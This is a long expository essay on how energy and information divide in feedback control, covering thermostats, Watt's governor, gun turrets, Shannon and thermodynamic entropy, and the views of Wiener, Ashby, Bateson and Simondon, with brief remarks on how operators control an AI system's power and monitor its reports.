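# Energy and information in feedback control, from Wiener's cybernetics to the control of AI

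## What do energy and information each do in a feedback loop?

Feedback control is a way of keeping a quantity at a desired value, such as the temperature of a room, the speed of an engine or the heading of a ship. A controller measures the quantity, compares it with the desired value, and uses the difference to correct what the system does next. The oldest such device that Mayr (1970) could find, in *The Origins of Feedback Control*, is a water clock by Ktesibios, a Greek mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, in which a float kept the water in a small tank at a constant level. The general study of feedback began only in the 1930s and 1940s, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in *Cybernetics* (1948).

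Every controller of this kind needs energy, because something has to push the valve or heat the air. It also needs information about how far the quantity has strayed. The two are easy to confuse because information always travels on something physical, such as a voltage, a moving rod or a change in pressure. How far they can be separated matters to anyone who has to control a powerful system. An AI system, for example, runs on electricity that its operators can cut off, and it also receives instructions and returns reports. Being able to cut the power gives the operators a different kind of control from being able to monitor the reports.

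### A room thermostat

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, describe how a digital thermostat controls a room's temperature. For example, the set point might be 20 °C in a room that has cooled to 18.5 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the electronics subtract it from the set point to get an error of 1.5 degrees. The controller turns that error into a command, a voltage that switches the heater on. The heater warms the air, the sensor measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats. Once the room is too warm, the command changes to "off".

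A signal is a physical change that matters because it indicates or commands a difference, however much energy it carries. An actuator is the part of a control system that acts on the world, such as a motor, a valve, a muscle or, here, the heater.

The signal runs from the air to the sensor, through the subtraction, and along a wire to the heater's switch. The heating power takes another route, from the mains through the heater into the air, and then out through the walls. Suppose the heater draws 2,000 watts and the command a hundredth of a watt. Doubling the heater's power would warm the room faster, but doubling the command's power would not, because the command only turns the heater on or off. If the switch jams in the "on" position, power keeps flowing to the heater, but the signal can no longer turn it off, so the room overheats.

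The routes of energy and information meet in two places. At the switch, the weak current controls the strong one. In the room, the heat that the power delivers changes the temperature that the sensor measures, and without this effect there would be no loop.

### Watt's governor

A steam engine slows down when its load grows and speeds up when the load drops. In 1788 James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton addressed this with a governor, a whirling pendulum that the millwright Thomas Mead had patented for windmills the year before. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and rods attached to the arms close the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens.

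The height of the balls in Watt's governor measures the engine's speed, and their pull moves the valve, using energy from the engine's own shaft. The same rods therefore carry both the measurement and the power to act on it. Bechhoefer's *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on control for physicists, calls such devices "direct acting" and applies the term to all regulators before 1900. The term fits Watt's design, but applying it to all of them is a little too sweeping, since engineers had already built relay governors, in which a second source of power moved the valve.

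Even on a shared path, the two jobs depend on different properties of the balls. An ideal whirling pendulum with nothing to push settles at a height

h = g/ω²

below its pivot, where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute h is about 25 cm, and at 66 turns about 20.5 cm, so a ten per cent rise in speed lifts the balls by a little over 4 cm. Their mass appears nowhere in the formula. Balls of twice the mass give the same reading and can push twice as hard.

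This independence holds only while the valve moves freely. A stiff valve keeps the balls from reaching the height that the speed alone would set, so a load on the power side distorts the measurement. Heavier balls reduce this error but don't eliminate it.

Philosophers have disputed whether a device like the governor handles information at all. In 1995, Tim van Gelder offered it as an example of a system that works without representing anything. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) attributes the appeal of his view to the fact that every interaction in the governor involves force, as when the arms push the valve shut. It replies that a part still counts as a representation if its informational content can be separated from the particular mechanism that carries it. Horsman and colleagues go further, concluding that all control systems compute, including the governor. Their conclusion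 depends on their own definition of computing, which treats the engine as the "user" of its governor, and readers may well find that definition hard to accept. The 2021 paper's narrower claim looks safe, because an engineer could replace the rods with an electrical speed sensor and a motor on the valve and keep exactly the same rule linking speed to valve opening.

### A powered gun turret

In a powered gun turret, the gunner turns a light handwheel to the angle he wants. A sensor measures the turret's actual angle, and a circuit produces a small voltage proportional to the error, the difference between the two angles. This voltage goes to an amplifier, a device in which a weak signal controls a stronger flow of energy from a separate source. Here the source is a generator, and the strong current drives the motor that turns the gun. As the turret nears the chosen angle, the error shrinks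 and so does the current.

If the error signal carries a few thousandths of a watt and the motor draws 5,000 watts, the gunner's arm supplies almost none of the turning power. Electronic Design's *What's All This Negative Feedback Stuff, Anyhow?* gives a more everyday example of a small child leading an ox and its loaded cart by tugging on a thin cord.

The steam valve on Watt's engine is an amplifier too, by the same definition, because a small pull on it controls a much larger flow of energy from the boiler. But the engine has no amplifier between the measurement and the valve. Bechhoefer credits the amplifier with letting engineers separate the sensor from the actuator and power each one separately. They could then choose a sensor delicate enough for the measurement and a motor strong enough for the load.

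A bimetallic thermostat with a metal coil that bends as it warms falls between the governor and the turret. The coil measures the temperature and supplies the force that closes the electrical contact, just as the governor's balls measure speed and move the valve. But closing the contact takes little force, and the heating current comes from a separate source.

The turret also fails differently when it loses energy than when it loses information. If someone cuts the generator's cable, the gun stays where it is, even though the error signal is still correct. Cutting the sensor's wire instead leaves ample power to swing the gun but nothing to stop it at the right angle.

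### Open loops, closed loops and oscillation

A control system is open-loop if its commands don't depend on the result. In Horsman and colleagues' example, a toaster heats for the time the user sets, whether the bread is fresh or stale. A closed-loop system uses feedback, which here means measuring the result of the last action and using it to correct the next one.

The measurement is essential to feedback control, as two windmills show. In 1745 Edmund Lee patented a mill whose sails tilted out of a strong wind against a counterweight. This limited the mill's speed, but the sails responded to the force of the wind and nothing measured how fast the mill turned, so Mayr does not count it as feedback control. Mead's mill of 1787 also had more than enough force, but it does count, because a pendulum driven by the mill measured its speed and adjusted the area of sail.

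The correction opposes the error in negative feedback and adds to it in positive feedback. Swapping the two wires that carry the turret's error signal changes negative feedback to positive. The generator, the motor and the size of every current stay the same, but the gun now turns away from the target.

Negative feedback can also make up for changes on the power side. Let the amplifier and motor turn each unit of input into g units of output, and let the loop subtract k times the output from the command. The output y for a command u is then

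y = g(u − ky), which gives y = gu/(1 + kg).

With g = 100 and k = 0.1, each unit of command yields 9.1 units of output. Wiener points out that the friction of a gun turret depends on the stiffness of its grease, which varies with the weather. If a cold night cuts g in half, to 50, the output falls to 8.3, a loss of about 8 per cent, whereas an open-loop turret would lose 50 per cent. The generator supplies the extra power. A sluggish turret leaves a larger error, which makes the amplifier release more current. Once the generator is at its limit, improving the signal will not help.

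Feedback can fail by correcting too much or too late. A radiator keeps giving off heat after its thermostat switches it off, so the room gets warmer than the thermostat's setting. When a ship's rudder swings too far, the correction in the other direction may overshoot by more. Engineers call this repeated overshooting "hunting". Wiener shows that in a loop whose only flaw is a fixed delay, errors die away only if the strength of the feedback, meaning the factor by which an error is multiplied on each trip round the loop, stays below 1. At a strength of 0.5, an error of 1 degree becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, and dies away. At 1.2, it becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and keeps growing until something breaks or the power runs out.

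This was a practical problem for the owners of steam engines. *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021) reports that about 75,000 engines in England alone had Watt governors in 1868, that engines often ran unsteadily, and that accidents were common. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first mathematical analysis of the problem that same year. A hunting engine has plenty of steam and a working governor, but the size and timing of the governor's corrections make the engine's speed oscillate.

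Wiener saw the same fault in patients with an injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Their muscles are strong, but when they reach for a cigarette, their hand swings past it and then back past it, in wider and wider sweeps.

### Bits and the two entropies

Watts and joules measure the energy in a loop, and bits measure the information. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely alternatives is true. Learning which of n equally likely alternatives is true gives log₂ n bits, so a thermometer with 16 equally likely levels gives 4 bits per reading.

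Alternatives are seldom equally likely. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, defined a measure that allows for this. The Shannon entropy of a set of possible messages is their average uncertainty in bits,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each message and the sum runs over all of them. A thermostat whose command is equally often "on" and "off" has an entropy of 1 bit per command. In a cold house where the command is "on" nine times in ten, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because most commands are no surprise.

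Control also depends on how much a sensor reading reveals about the thing it measures. Mutual information measures this as the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or warm enough, and a sensor gives the right answer nine times in ten. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the reading and 0.47 bits after it, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A perfect sensor would give 1 bit, and a sensor that answered at random would give none, regardless of how much power it used.

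Thermodynamic entropy is an older, physical quantity, measured in joules per kelvin. It cannot decrease in an isolated system. When a body at a steady absolute temperature T takes in heat Q, its entropy rises by Q/T, so 300 joules of heat flowing into a room at 300 K (27 °C) add 1 joule per kelvin. Friction in the turret's bearings raises entropy through dissipation, the conversion of usable energy into heat that can no longer do work.

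The two entropies share a name because they share a formula. In statistical physics the thermodynamic entropy of a system is

S = −k Σ p ln p,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and p is the probability of each microscopic state, meaning each detailed arrangement of the system's particles. Apart from the constant and the base of the logarithm, this is Shannon's expression. But the probabilities may belong to quite different things. A thermostat's contact is open or closed, which is 1 bit at most. The gram of copper in that contact has a thermodynamic entropy of about 0.52 joules per kelvin at room temperature, and in bits that comes to roughly 5 × 10²². If the thermostat starts to switch on nine times in ten rather than five, the entropy of its commands falls by half, and the copper's own entropy stays where it was.

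The two become one physical quantity only when the probabilities describe the same microscopic states. Picture a single gas molecule in a box, equally likely to be in the left half or the right. Not knowing which half is 1 bit of uncertainty, and that same uncertainty contributes k ln 2, about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, to the thermodynamic entropy of the gas. (Maxwell's "demon", an imaginary being that sorts molecules by observing them, exploits exactly this overlap.)

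Multiplying k ln 2 by a temperature gives an energy. At 300 K,

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

which is the heat that goes with one bit of thermodynamic entropy when it passes into surroundings at that temperature. It is a very small amount. The thermostat's command, at a hundredth of a watt, uses more than 10¹⁸ times as much every second, and the heater uses 200,000 times more than the command.

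## What did Wiener claim about energy and information?

Wiener made his main statements about energy and information in a short 1943 paper written with two colleagues, in *Cybernetics*, and in a popular book that followed it. Some of them seem to conflict. He wrote that information is neither matter nor energy, and that energy is not the most important thing to account for when describing a nerve cell. He also wrote that transferring information always takes some energy. Reading each statement in context resolves most of the apparent conflict, but one part remains.

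### Energy in the 1943 paper

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor that would use an enemy aircraft's track to forecast its position when a shell arrived. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback.

The two men developed this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), they classified the behaviour of animals and machines by what an observer can detect from outside. They looked at an object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and its input (any outside event that changes it), rather than what it is made of.

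They first divide behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy in its output, and passive when that energy comes directly from the input, as with a thrown stone. Stored energy counts as the object's own, so a cat using energy from yesterday's meal is still behaving actively. The powered gun turret is also active if one counts the generator as part of it.

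The rest of the scheme does not use energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues divide active behaviour into random and purposeful, and divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake striking at a frog has a goal but no feedback, since the strike is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A cat chasing a mouse uses feedback and also predicts, because it runs towards where the mouse will be.

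"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" distinguishes two senses in which engineers used the word "feed-back". In the broad sense, some of a machine's output energy returns to it as input, as in an electrical amplifier. In the narrow sense, the error between an object and its goal controls what the object does next. The paper adopts the narrow sense, and this is where Wiener's work first separates feedback as a signal from feedback as returned energy. The paper blurs the distinction slightly by treating returned energy as positive feedback, although an amplifier can also return part of its output with the sign reversed.

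The classification also leaves out some behaviour that uses feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues count a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy the bird controls stays outside it, in the moving air, and they subdivide only active behaviour. A hawk that soars towards its prey and corrects its course by sight therefore has no place among the feedback behaviours, although it is plainly using feedback. The source of the energy is a poor guide to whether there is control. The three men conceded that their criteria were of mixed kinds and that other classifications were possible.

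Near its end, the paper compares how animals and machines handle energy. Machines usually have large differences of electrical potential and can release energy quickly, while in organisms the energy is more evenly spread and less mobile. The paper still holds that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both. A torpedo that seeks its target and a cat that chases a mouse can belong to the same class even though their energy supplies are quite different.

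*A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a later account of the same period, makes a stronger claim than the 1943 paper. It recalls that considerations of energy were "immaterial" to the problem and that information went round the circuit. The 1943 paper uses energy to make its first division, and it discusses signals without offering a way to measure the information in them.

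### Power engineering and communication engineering

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener describes a split in electrical engineering between power engineering and communication engineering, which Germans knew as the split between strong and weak currents. The German names are misleading, because communication engineering can deal with currents of any size, he writes, including those that swing a massive gun turret. Its main interest is reproducing a signal accurately, whereas power engineering is concerned with economy of energy. The signal may be the tap of a telegraph key, or the turn of a ship's wheel, which the angle of the rudder has to reproduce. A steering motor that wastes half its electricity is poor power engineering, but good communication engineering if the rudder follows the wheel exactly.

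Wiener then applied the distinction to the body. He wrote that nineteenth-century scientists saw a living organism above all as a heat engine that burns sugars, fats and proteins, and focused on its balance of fuel and output. He thought a better comparison was the vacuum tube, which amplified signals in the electronics of his day. A tube draws power from an outside source and wastes almost all of it, yet can do its job very well. Wiener argued that neurons work under much the same conditions, with a fairly small supply of power from the blood. He described their function in terms of message, noise, quantity of information and coding, and wrote that the bookkeeping "most essential to describe their function is not one of energy".

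This claim still allows an energy account a secondary role, because it concerns only what is "most essential". On the same page, Wiener says that automatic machines are linked to the outside world by their energy flow as well as by messages. His argument also depends on power being plentiful. That was a fair assumption for a vacuum tube plugged into the mains, but whether it holds for the brain is an empirical question that the comparison with tubes does not settle.

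Wiener's best-known sentence on the subject, "Information is information, not matter or energy," comes at the end of the chapter on computing machines and the nervous system, in a paragraph about waste heat. He writes that a large computing machine, whether electronic or a brain, uses considerable power, all of which ends up as heat. Blood leaves the brain a fraction of a degree warmer than it enters. The tubes of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used kilowatts, and without cooling such a machine would overheat and break down. Yet the energy spent on each operation is almost vanishingly small, and Wiener says it does not adequately measure the machine's performance. He adds that the brain does not secrete thought as the liver secretes bile, or put it out as energy, as a muscle does its work.

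In this sentence Wiener is arguing against materialists who expect thought to be a product that one could weigh or measure in joules. Two computers, for example, can draw the same current even if only one gives right answers. The sentence can hardly mean that information can exist without matter or be processed without energy, since Wiener has just described the heat that a brain and a computer give off.

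### Information as negative entropy

To replace the energy account with another, Wiener needed something to count. He counted information in bits, as the uncertainty that a measurement removes. One of his examples is a message that arrives mixed with noise. If the message varies in strength with a mean square of a, the noise with a mean square of b, and both follow a bell curve, then receiving the two together gives

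½ log₂((a + b)/b) bits

about the message. In an electrical circuit these mean squares are proportional to power. When the message has three times the power of the noise, each reading gives 1 bit. Doubling the power of both leaves it at 1 bit. Power matters here only as a ratio, and with no noise at all the formula gives an infinite amount of information for any message, however weak.

Wiener called information "negative entropy" because his formula for it is Shannon's with the sign reversed. His formula measures the uncertainty that a message removes rather than the uncertainty before it arrives.

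He also applied the idea to Maxwell's demon, which guards a small gate in a wall that divides a container of gas into compartments A and B. The demon lets fast molecules through from A to B and slow ones from B to A. B grows hotter and A colder, apparently without any work, and a heat engine placed between them could then run on the temperature difference. That would break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Wiener thought it too easy to declare such a being impossible, and asked what it would need to operate.

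The demon would need to know each molecule's speed and where it will strike the wall, and some physical process, such as light, has to carry that information. This link means the gas is no longer isolated, so the second law applies to the gas and the demon together. Wiener allows that the signals might carry very little energy, and that for a considerable time the transfer of energy might matter far less than that of information. But under quantum mechanics, measuring a particle's position or momentum changes its energy by at least a minimum amount, which depends on the frequency of the light. He concludes that "all coupling is strictly a coupling involving energy". Eventually the demon picks up the random motion of its surroundings and can no longer tell fast molecules from slow ones. Before then it can do useful work, and Wiener suggests that enzymes may be temporary demons of this kind.

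Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, retells the story of Maxwell's demon for general readers. He says that in nineteenth-century physics, getting information seemed to require no energy. But the demon can see a molecule only if light hits the molecule and then the demon's eye. Light in equilibrium with the gas comes equally from every direction, so the demon can see no more than it could in the dark. It can keep working only with light from outside, at a different temperature from the gas. People on Earth have such light, because the sun is at thousands of degrees and the things it lights up are at around 10 to 15 °C.

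In this version, the demon cannot see by light at the same temperature as the gas, even though a box filled with that light contains energy, so the amount of energy is not the demon's main difficulty.

### Line noise and light quanta

Later in the same chapter, Wiener generalizes from the demon's difficulty. He writes that any transfer of information takes some energy, so there is "no sharp boundary between energetic coupling and informational coupling". Two systems are coupled energetically when one affects the other through the energy it transfers, and informationally when it does so through the message it transfers. This wording can safely be dated only to the revised edition of 1954. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian who introduced the 1989 reprint, notes that several chapters hardly changed but that the revised edition as a whole differs significantly from the first.

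Wiener gives two grounds. One, which he calls crude, is the noise in a telephone line or an amplifier. An electric current consists of separate electrons, so it always fluctuates a little, and the fluctuations can drown out a message. The sender therefore has to put some power into the message to make it stand out. In Wiener's formula, more information per reading requires more power if the noise is fixed, but halving the noise halves the power needed for the same information. Sending a message over a noisy line therefore takes power, but there is no fixed amount that it must take.

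Wiener's other reason, which he considers more fundamental, is that light comes in quanta, separate lumps whose energy depends on the frequency, and no radiation can carry less than one. A quantum of green light has about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The thermostat's command, at a hundredth of a watt, uses the energy of about 25,000 trillion such quanta every second. Whether the physics supports so general a claim about all messages is a separate question.

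Wiener immediately qualifies the claim by saying that a light quantum is very small for most practical purposes, and that an effective informational coupling needs only a small transfer of energy. His example is the growth of a tree, where a large local fall in entropy goes with "quite a moderate energy transfer" from the sun. This is a poor example because sunlight is the tree's energy supply, and the starch in its leaves stores part of that energy. A better one would be a flash of red light that makes a lettuce seed germinate, because the seed then grows on energy it already holds.

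### Do the statements conflict?

On one reading they fit together. Information always needs a physical carrier, and the carrier always involves some energy, but the amount of energy doesn't explain what the message does. In Wiener's example of the Panama Canal locks, the control room sends orders to the locomotives that tow ships through, and it has indicators that show whether the locomotives have carried them out. Without the indicators, the lock master might wrongly assume that a locomotive had stopped and send a battleship into the gates. An indicator might use the same amount of electricity whether it showed "moving" or "stopped", but the safety of the gates depends on which one it shows.

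Wiener's wording in *Cybernetics* supports this reading. He writes about the "main interest" of an engineer, the "most essential" bookkeeping and an "adequate measure" of performance, all of which concern what to count when describing a system. In the same book, he says that all coupling involves energy, 74 pages before he writes "Information is information". If the two statements contradicted each other, he would have had to miss it both when he wrote the book and when he revised it in 1961.

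The case for a conflict rests partly on "no sharp boundary", but Wiener's argument against a boundary is weak. If informational couplings differ from energetic ones only by degree, it seems too strong to say that information is something other than energy. Watt's governor gives this objection some force, because the same rods carry the measurement and push the valve. But the fact that every message takes some energy only rules out dividing links into those that transfer energy and those that transfer none. We can still ask which property of a link produces the effect. A book can hold down loose papers by its weight, but its weight has nothing to do with whether it changes a reader's mind. Even in the governor, as long as the valve moves freely, the mass of the balls affects only the push on the valve and not the measurement.

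Wiener's use of the word "entropy" causes a more serious difficulty. He calls information negative entropy both when he writes about the demon's molecules and when he writes about messages on a telephone line. If information is negative thermodynamic entropy, then at a given temperature each bit corresponds to a definite amount of heat, kT ln 2, and the energy and information accounts are not independent.

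That is correct for the demon, which has information about the same molecules whose entropy it lowers, but not for a thermostat's command or a telephone call. Wiener moves between the two cases without saying so. He even describes the rule that no operation on a message can, on average, add information as a precise application of the second law.

His claim that energy is not the essential account therefore holds for a thermostat or a gun turret, where the signal's energy is tiny compared with the energy it controls. It fails for Maxwell's demon, which on average gains no more energy from each molecule than it uses to observe that molecule. Enzymes and neurons lie between these cases, and Wiener doesn't explain how to tell which account a given system needs.

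### How historians have read him

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles is the best-known critic of the idea that information can stand apart from matter. Her book *How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles, 1999) traces "how information lost its body", meaning how people came to think of information as separate from the material that carries it. *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice* (ahorbinski, 2014), a review of the book, includes among her examples Wiener's suggestion in the 1950s that a human being could theoretically be telegraphed. The review also quotes a passage in which Hayles calls the separation of information from its medium an "imaginary act".

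Hayles traces much of this to the Macy conferences, where Wiener and other scientists discussed cybernetics between 1946 and 1953. According to Steen's outline of her chapter on the conferences, the view that information matters more than matter or energy won out. Hayles (1994), in *Boundary Disputes*, had already argued that a self-sufficient world of information is an illusion, because it depends on the materials it is supposed to have left behind.

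This criticism of Wiener is only partly fair. His arguments about the demon's eye and the light quantum are that information needs a physical carrier, and Hayles could have used them herself. But her criticism does apply to his idea of telegraphing a person, which assumes that a pattern can pass from one carrier to another with nothing lost. Engineers can safely make that assumption about a governor's rods, because the only reading the valve needs is the engine's speed, but nobody has shown that a person can be reduced to a list of readings in the same way.

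Heims's introduction to Wiener's book raises a different doubt, about whether order depends on information. Wiener described living things and machines as islands of order in a universe that is running down, and he attributed much of that order to information. Heims cites later work by the chemist Ilya Prigogine, who found that systems far from equilibrium can settle into complex, stable patterns on their own, without anything like Maxwell's demon to sort their parts. If so, order can arise without any message. Wiener came close to admitting this when he conceded that many astronomical phenomena also resist the rise of entropy locally, though they only faintly resemble life.

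## How did other cyberneticians divide energy from information?

Wiener left no rule for deciding whether to describe a system in terms of energy or information. Other writers on cybernetics tried to separate the two more clearly. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took the energy for granted and counted only information. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked whose energy a response uses, and the philosopher Gilbert Simondon asked where a machine's energy and information come from. Peter Corning, who writes on evolution and complex systems, objected that the usual measures of information leave out what information does, and proposed to measure it by the energy it controls.

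### Ashby and the energy supply

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) uses a rabbit's egg cell to explain his approach. Biologists had asked why the egg doesn't stay an egg, and answered by pointing to its sources of energy, such as the fat it can burn. Ashby takes it for granted that the egg has plenty of energy and will grow into something. He asks why it grows into a rabbit rather than a dog, a fish or a shapeless tumour.

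Ashby defines cybernetics as the study of systems that are "open to energy but closed to information and control". The word "closed" is confusing here, because a thermostat responds to the weather outside. He means that a description of the system has to record every signal or other influence that helps determine what a part does, but it need not record the energy that comes in.

This assumes that there is enough energy and that changes in the supply don't affect what the system does. For an electrical machine that is sensitive to changes in the mains voltage, Ashby treats the voltage as one more disturbance that the controller must respond to. His account therefore includes an unsteady supply as information the controller needs, rather than as an amount of energy. This approach helps less when the supply runs out, because a controller with full information about a power cut may still be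 unable to act.

### The law of requisite variety

For Ashby, a regulator works by keeping information about disturbances from reaching the variable it controls. Suppose a buyer tests two water baths for a day under the same disturbances and compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the disturbances.

Ashby pictures regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. The table below is for a room with a four-setting heater. Without heating, the room would stay at 20 °C in mild weather and be up to 15 degrees cooler in colder weather.

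| Weather lowers the room by | Off (adds 0) | Low (adds 5) | Medium (adds 10) | High (adds 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 20 °C | 25 °C | 30 °C | 35 °C |
| 5 degrees | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C | 30 °C |
| 10 degrees | 10 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C |
| 15 degrees | 5 °C | 10 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C |

With all four settings, the regulator can hold the room at 20 °C in any weather. With only "off" and "medium", the best it can do is limit the outcomes to two, 20 °C in two kinds of weather and 15 °C in the other two.

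No other pair of settings could bring that down to one. Every temperature in a column is different, so a regulator that never changes its setting lets four kinds of weather produce four temperatures. To get the same temperature in a new row, it has to move to a new column. Two columns can keep the temperature the same for only two rows, and after that a new temperature has to appear. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. If variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes Ashby's law of requisite variety,

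V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Ashby wrote that "only variety can destroy variety". If a regulator with two settings (1 bit of variety) faces four kinds of weather (2 bits), at least 1 bit of variety remains in the outcome.

The law gives a minimum, and a regulator may do worse. Take a more powerful heater whose only settings are "off" and "full", where "full" adds 20 degrees. It also has two responses, but each kind of weather now leaves the room at a different temperature whatever the regulator does. The extra power doesn't help, because the settings are in the wrong places. (Real on/off thermostats manage well because they switch many times during one cold spell. Ten on/off choices in a row make 1,024 possible patterns, which is a lot more variety than two.)

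The law in this form also requires that no outcome appears twice in a column. When outcomes do repeat, the surroundings already do some of the regulating. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of blow to much the same small effect. He contrasts it with an unarmoured fencer, who has to see each thrust coming. If each outcome appears up to k times in a column, the minimum falls by log₂ k. If insulation changed the four losses in the table to 0, 0, 10 and 10 degrees, k would be 2 and the minimum would fall by 1 bit to zero. The settings "off" and "medium" would then be enough to keep the room at 20 °C.

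Having enough responses is no use to a regulator that can't tell which one to make. Ashby also proves the law for Shannon entropies, and with mutual information his result can be written as

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − I(disturbances; responses).

A regulator that chose among all four heater settings at random would have 2 bits of variety, but its choices would share no information with the weather, so the room's temperature would be at least as uncertain as the weather. Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how well it can regulate.

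One of his exercises applies this to a ship. The bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. The engine orders can carry about 0.63 bits per second and the rudder orders about 5.64, for a total of roughly 6.3, whatever the engine's horsepower. Since ships normally stay under control, the disturbances from gusts, traffic and shoals must normally have less variety than that.

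The available power still affects the table, because physics determines what the entries are. If the wiring can't carry enough current for the "high" setting, that column disappears, and the regulator loses a response even though the information it has hasn't changed. Ashby is right that his law owes nothing to experiment or to the properties of matter, since it concerns only how entries can be arranged in rows and columns. This is why the same law can be applied to a heater, a ship's crew or the people overseeing an AI system. His method works well as long as the energy supply doesn't change the table.

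### Bateson's stone and dog

Ashby did not need to say where a system's energy comes from. In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson made the source of the energy part of his definition of mental process, a term he did not restrict to brains. Two of his criteria are that a difference triggers the process and that the process needs "collateral energy", energy that the responding system already has.

Bateson illustrates difference with a thick dot of chalk on a blackboard. A fingertip lowered straight onto the dot doesn't feel it, but one that slides across the board feels the dot's edge at once. He illustrates collateral energy with a kick. A kicked stone moves with energy from the kick, whereas a kicked dog responds with energy from its own metabolism.

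As a rough example, a kick that gives 5 joules to a half-kilogram stone sends it off at about 4.5 metres per second, which anyone who knows the kick and the stone can work out. The same kick might make a 20-kilogram dog run away at 8 metres per second, which takes 640 joules, or it might make the dog bite, and the 5 joules don't determine which. Bateson admits that the contrast isn't perfect, since a hard enough kick would also send the dog flying like a stone.

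Bateson writes that living things typically combine two energy systems. One opens or closes a tap, and the energy of the other flows through it. Pumps or gravity move the water, not the hand that turns the tap. The size of the response need not have a simple relation to the size of the trigger. Bateson thought a gun was a poor comparison because the responder has to be ready to respond again. A simple gun spends its energy in one sequence and someone then has to reload it, while in an organism the end of one response prepares the way for the next.

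Bateson gave two arguments that difference is not energy. The first is that a difference is usually a ratio between similar things and so has no units, whereas energy does. This argument is weak because many differences have units, including the thermostat's error of 1.5 degrees. The second, which is better, is that something that doesn't happen can have effects, as when a tax office acts because someone hasn't sent a return. The missing return brings no energy into the office, but the office needs energy to notice, because someone or something has to compare the returns that arrived with a list of the people who owe one. The example is therefore consistent with Wiener's view that information always requires some energy. It shows that the event that triggers a response need not supply the energy for it.

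Bateson's own example of a redwood forest fits his division between energy and information less well. If one species becomes unusually common or rare, its numbers return to their usual level within a few years, but it is hard to point to any sense organ in the forest. Bateson suggests that the available amounts of the food, water and sunlight that the species need also act as the signals. A shortage of food would then both signal that there are too many deer and kill some of them by depriving them of energy. The deer have no separate supply of energy for responding to the signal.

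Harries-Jones (1995) reports in *A Recursive Vision* that Bateson came to believe, in the last decade of his life, that ecology should be explained primarily through patterns of information. Most ecologists worked with biomass and energy budgets. The forest gives little reason to put information first, because the correction happens through starvation.

### Simondon and the two inputs of a machine

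In *Technical Mentality*, Simondon used the separation of energy and information to distinguish industry from craft. A craftsman supplies both, the energy from his muscles and the information from his training and senses. A sculptor may push the chisel with one hand and steer it with the other, but a single nervous system coordinates the two. A glass-blower's breath expands the bubble, and its rhythm controls how fast the glass changes shape. Simondon says that glass-making becomes industrial when a compressor supplies the air.

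Simondon calls the machine a relay with two inputs, one for energy and one for information. The information modulates the energy, that is, varies its flow, and the result is what the machine produces. He adds that relays can work in series, so that a very weak source of energy controls a very strong one.

He had lectured on amplification in 1962, and the Portuguese version of the lecture, *A amplificação nos processos de informação*, describes "modulating" amplification as working by limitation. A triode, the simplest amplifying vacuum tube, is an example. A hot electrode gives off electrons, and a high-voltage supply pulls them through a wire grid to another electrode. Making the grid more negative holds back more of the electrons, and making it less negative lets more through. The grid only restricts a flow that the supply would drive anyway, as a tap does with water.

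Watt's governor fits Simondon's account of industry less well. A steam engine is an industrial machine, yet its shaft supplies both the information about its speed and the force that moves the valve. Most of the governor's information may have come from the people who designed and adjusted it, which would resolve the difficulty. Simondon says that information enters an industrial machine at several stages: when people invent it, when they build and adjust it, when an operator learns to use it, and when the operator runs it. Different people usually do these jobs, and he thought this division harmed both the worker and the inventor.

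These stages also matter to Ashby's table. A heater with the settings "off" and "medium" and a heater with "off" and "full" both receive 1 bit per command, but only the one with "medium" can use that bit against those four kinds of weather. The designer chose the settings before the first command was sent, so counting the bits that reach a working machine leaves out the information already built into it.

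### Corning's control information

Raymond Ruyer, another French philosopher, thought that Simondon's two inputs could not be measured against each other. According to *Ruyer and Simondon on Technological Inventiveness* (2017), he accepted that information requires physical resources, but held that these have no common measure with the resources needed to carry out an industrial project.

Corning tried to provide a common measure, first in *Control information* (2001) and then in *Control Information Theory* (2007). He objects that Shannon's measure, which Wiener shared, ignores the function of information. RAT, TAR and ART contain the same letters but have different meanings, and they mean nothing to someone who knows no English. He is right that bits don't measure consequences, since a command to switch on a lamp and a command to launch a missile may each be 1 bit.

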